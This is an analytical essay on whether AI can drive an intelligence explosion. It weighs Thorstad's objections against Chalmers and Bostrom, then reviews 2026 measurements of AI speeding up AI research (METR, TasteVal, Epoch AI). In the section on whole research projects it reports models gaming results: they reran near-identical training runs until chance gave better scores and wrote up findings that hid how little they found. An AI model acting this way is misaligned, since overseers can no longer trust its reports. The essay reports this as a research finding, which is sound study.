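He first asks for evidence in proportion to the claim. Even exponential growth can be slow. If intelligence grew at 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion assume even faster growth. Fast growth also often stops. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but growth slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

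Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would have the same trouble as human researchers, because the easy discoveries will already have been made.

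This is a serious but not decisive problem for the proportionality thesis, because AI progress could itself increase the research effort. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes three times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI do four times as much research, the next will take only three-quarters as long. If it lets AI do only twice as much, the next will take one and a half times as long. At that rate, if the first doubling took one year, the tenth would take 38. Drug companies and chipmakers had to hire more people as their problems got harder, but AI companies could run more copies of a model if they had enough computers.

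Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be building data centres, running long experiments or waiting for people to make decisions. But a tenfold speedup would still be enormous, and researchers can sometimes find a method that avoids the slow step.

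Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth, since chips need energy, materials and factories, and transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms. Such limits surely exist, but evolution gives us a reason to think they are far above the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as fifty million brains. The brain shows that the laws of physics allow this efficiency, though engineers may never match it.

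His last general argument is that large increases in computing have brought only modest improvements in performance. Transistor counts grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing produced roughly linear gains.

The result for chess and Go depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points of Elo rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, though not necessarily in intelligence. We can't learn whether returns are diminishing until we have chosen a measure that matters, which for self-improvement would be skill at AI research.

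Thorstad is most convincing on the weakness of the opposing case. Chalmers's comparison with Turing comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when many easy discoveries were left, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth generation of AI. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design a computer.

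Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In one of Bostrom's examples, recalcitrance falls as the system becomes more intelligent. The system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom supports the assumption of falling recalcitrance with the history of computer hardware, which he supposes improved under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold, so hardware was becoming harder to improve.

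### What AI companies report about their own research

Researchers can now measure how much AI helps with AI research, which neither Good nor Chalmers could do. But an AI that makes human researchers faster differs from one that produces a better successor without their help. The first could gradually turn into the second as people do less of the work, so it is important to notice what people still contribute.

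Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic has also said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. That percentage is hard to interpret because a few decisions can matter more than all the rest. OpenAI reports that its researchers' output of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, more than doubled with GPT-5.6. This shows that they are using AI more, but not necessarily that they are discovering more with it.

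The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed roughly fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Using the 1.9 estimate, other causes alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its earlier level.

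Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Still, AI probably made some difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against Thorstad's argument for the near future, though he was mainly concerned with growth over many orders of magnitude.

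Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

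The extrapolation depends on that "if". One doubling of the pace is like the first row or two of the table above, where constant and shrinking gains look much the same. To show that the process compounds, researchers would have to find that better models keep speeding up research by larger amounts, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

A researcher has to decide what to try as well as write the code. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models can design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and kept the details secret so that no model could have learned the answers.

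The model under test described each experiment to a separate coding agent, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results. The coding agent was the same in every run. Each run could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

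They measured how much computing each researcher needed to reach a given score. If an expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

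Chalmers's argument depends on this kind of ability, since a better judge of experiments can help to train a better model. The models were reaching good answers much faster, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they took, kept doubling every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI's submissions for new ideas. Most adjusted a known method or combined several. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the result doesn't show that people are more original. The test therefore leaves open whether AI will find the new methods that Chalmers expected to replace old ones once the old ones reached their limits.

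The tasks also came with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the score. But it fits Epoch AI's finding that models have trouble judging which results matter. In TasteVal, too, the best people checked how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while one of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment to measure the variation.

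### Can AI carry out a whole research project?

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI report a harder test, in which AI had to find its own idea as well as test it. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train a language model. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used for AI, and no internet access.

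After Owen and Bye allowed for how much GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed down training, its gain was 15 per cent of the human method's, and the model apparently achieved this by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote up their results in a way that hid how little they had found. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

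Inflated results are a particular danger for recursive self-improvement. If a system mistakes noise for progress and builds its next version on it, later versions may stop improving while the reported results still show gains. This kind of error can't last long under natural selection, because a useless mutation doesn't keep producing extra offspring.

The comparison was demanding because Owen and Bye chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human teams with the same budget might also have failed to find anything as good. But two newer models didn't match the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reconstructing the method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

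Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research and asked the researchers behind each project to judge the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A different model failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the study came from a Princeton project whose members wrote down their predictions before the agents started. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but the failures fit Owen and Bye's results.

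### Has any system produced a better successor?

The most direct test would be to have a model build its own replacement, from the first idea to the finished system. The post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ("SOTA" means state of the art) says this would be far too expensive, and instead reports a test in which models train a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Success at this shows that AI can improve a piece of machine learning, but the network only labels pictures and can't improve anything itself.

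The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after getting only a rather vague instruction. So one AI helped to make another, but Luna is the cheaper and less capable of the two, and the later stages of training start from a model that already exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine was similarly limited because it rewrote the code around a language model that stayed the same.

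Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have reached full self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no GPT-5.6 model reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

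So far, the evidence is that AI speeds up research that people lead and can take over large parts of the work. No one has shown a system producing a more capable successor on its own.

### How close is the process to sustaining itself?

Whether AI takes over research or only helps with it may matter more than how much that help speeds it up. Jaffe and Sherburn use an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to work out when AI progress could sustain itself. In this model, each extra point on an index of AI capabilities has to raise the effective amount of research by about 15 per cent, or each improvement will add too little to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect at about 9 per cent, but they didn't count AI's growing skill at choosing experiments.

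When Jaffe and Sherburn added that skill, the process could sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues thought plausible. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that their measurements on one chip also hold for research in huge data centres, and that the recent trend will last.

It also assumes that AI runs the entire laboratory. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the process sustains itself only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of spending. On this model, AI could make human researchers much faster without starting the explosion that Good described.
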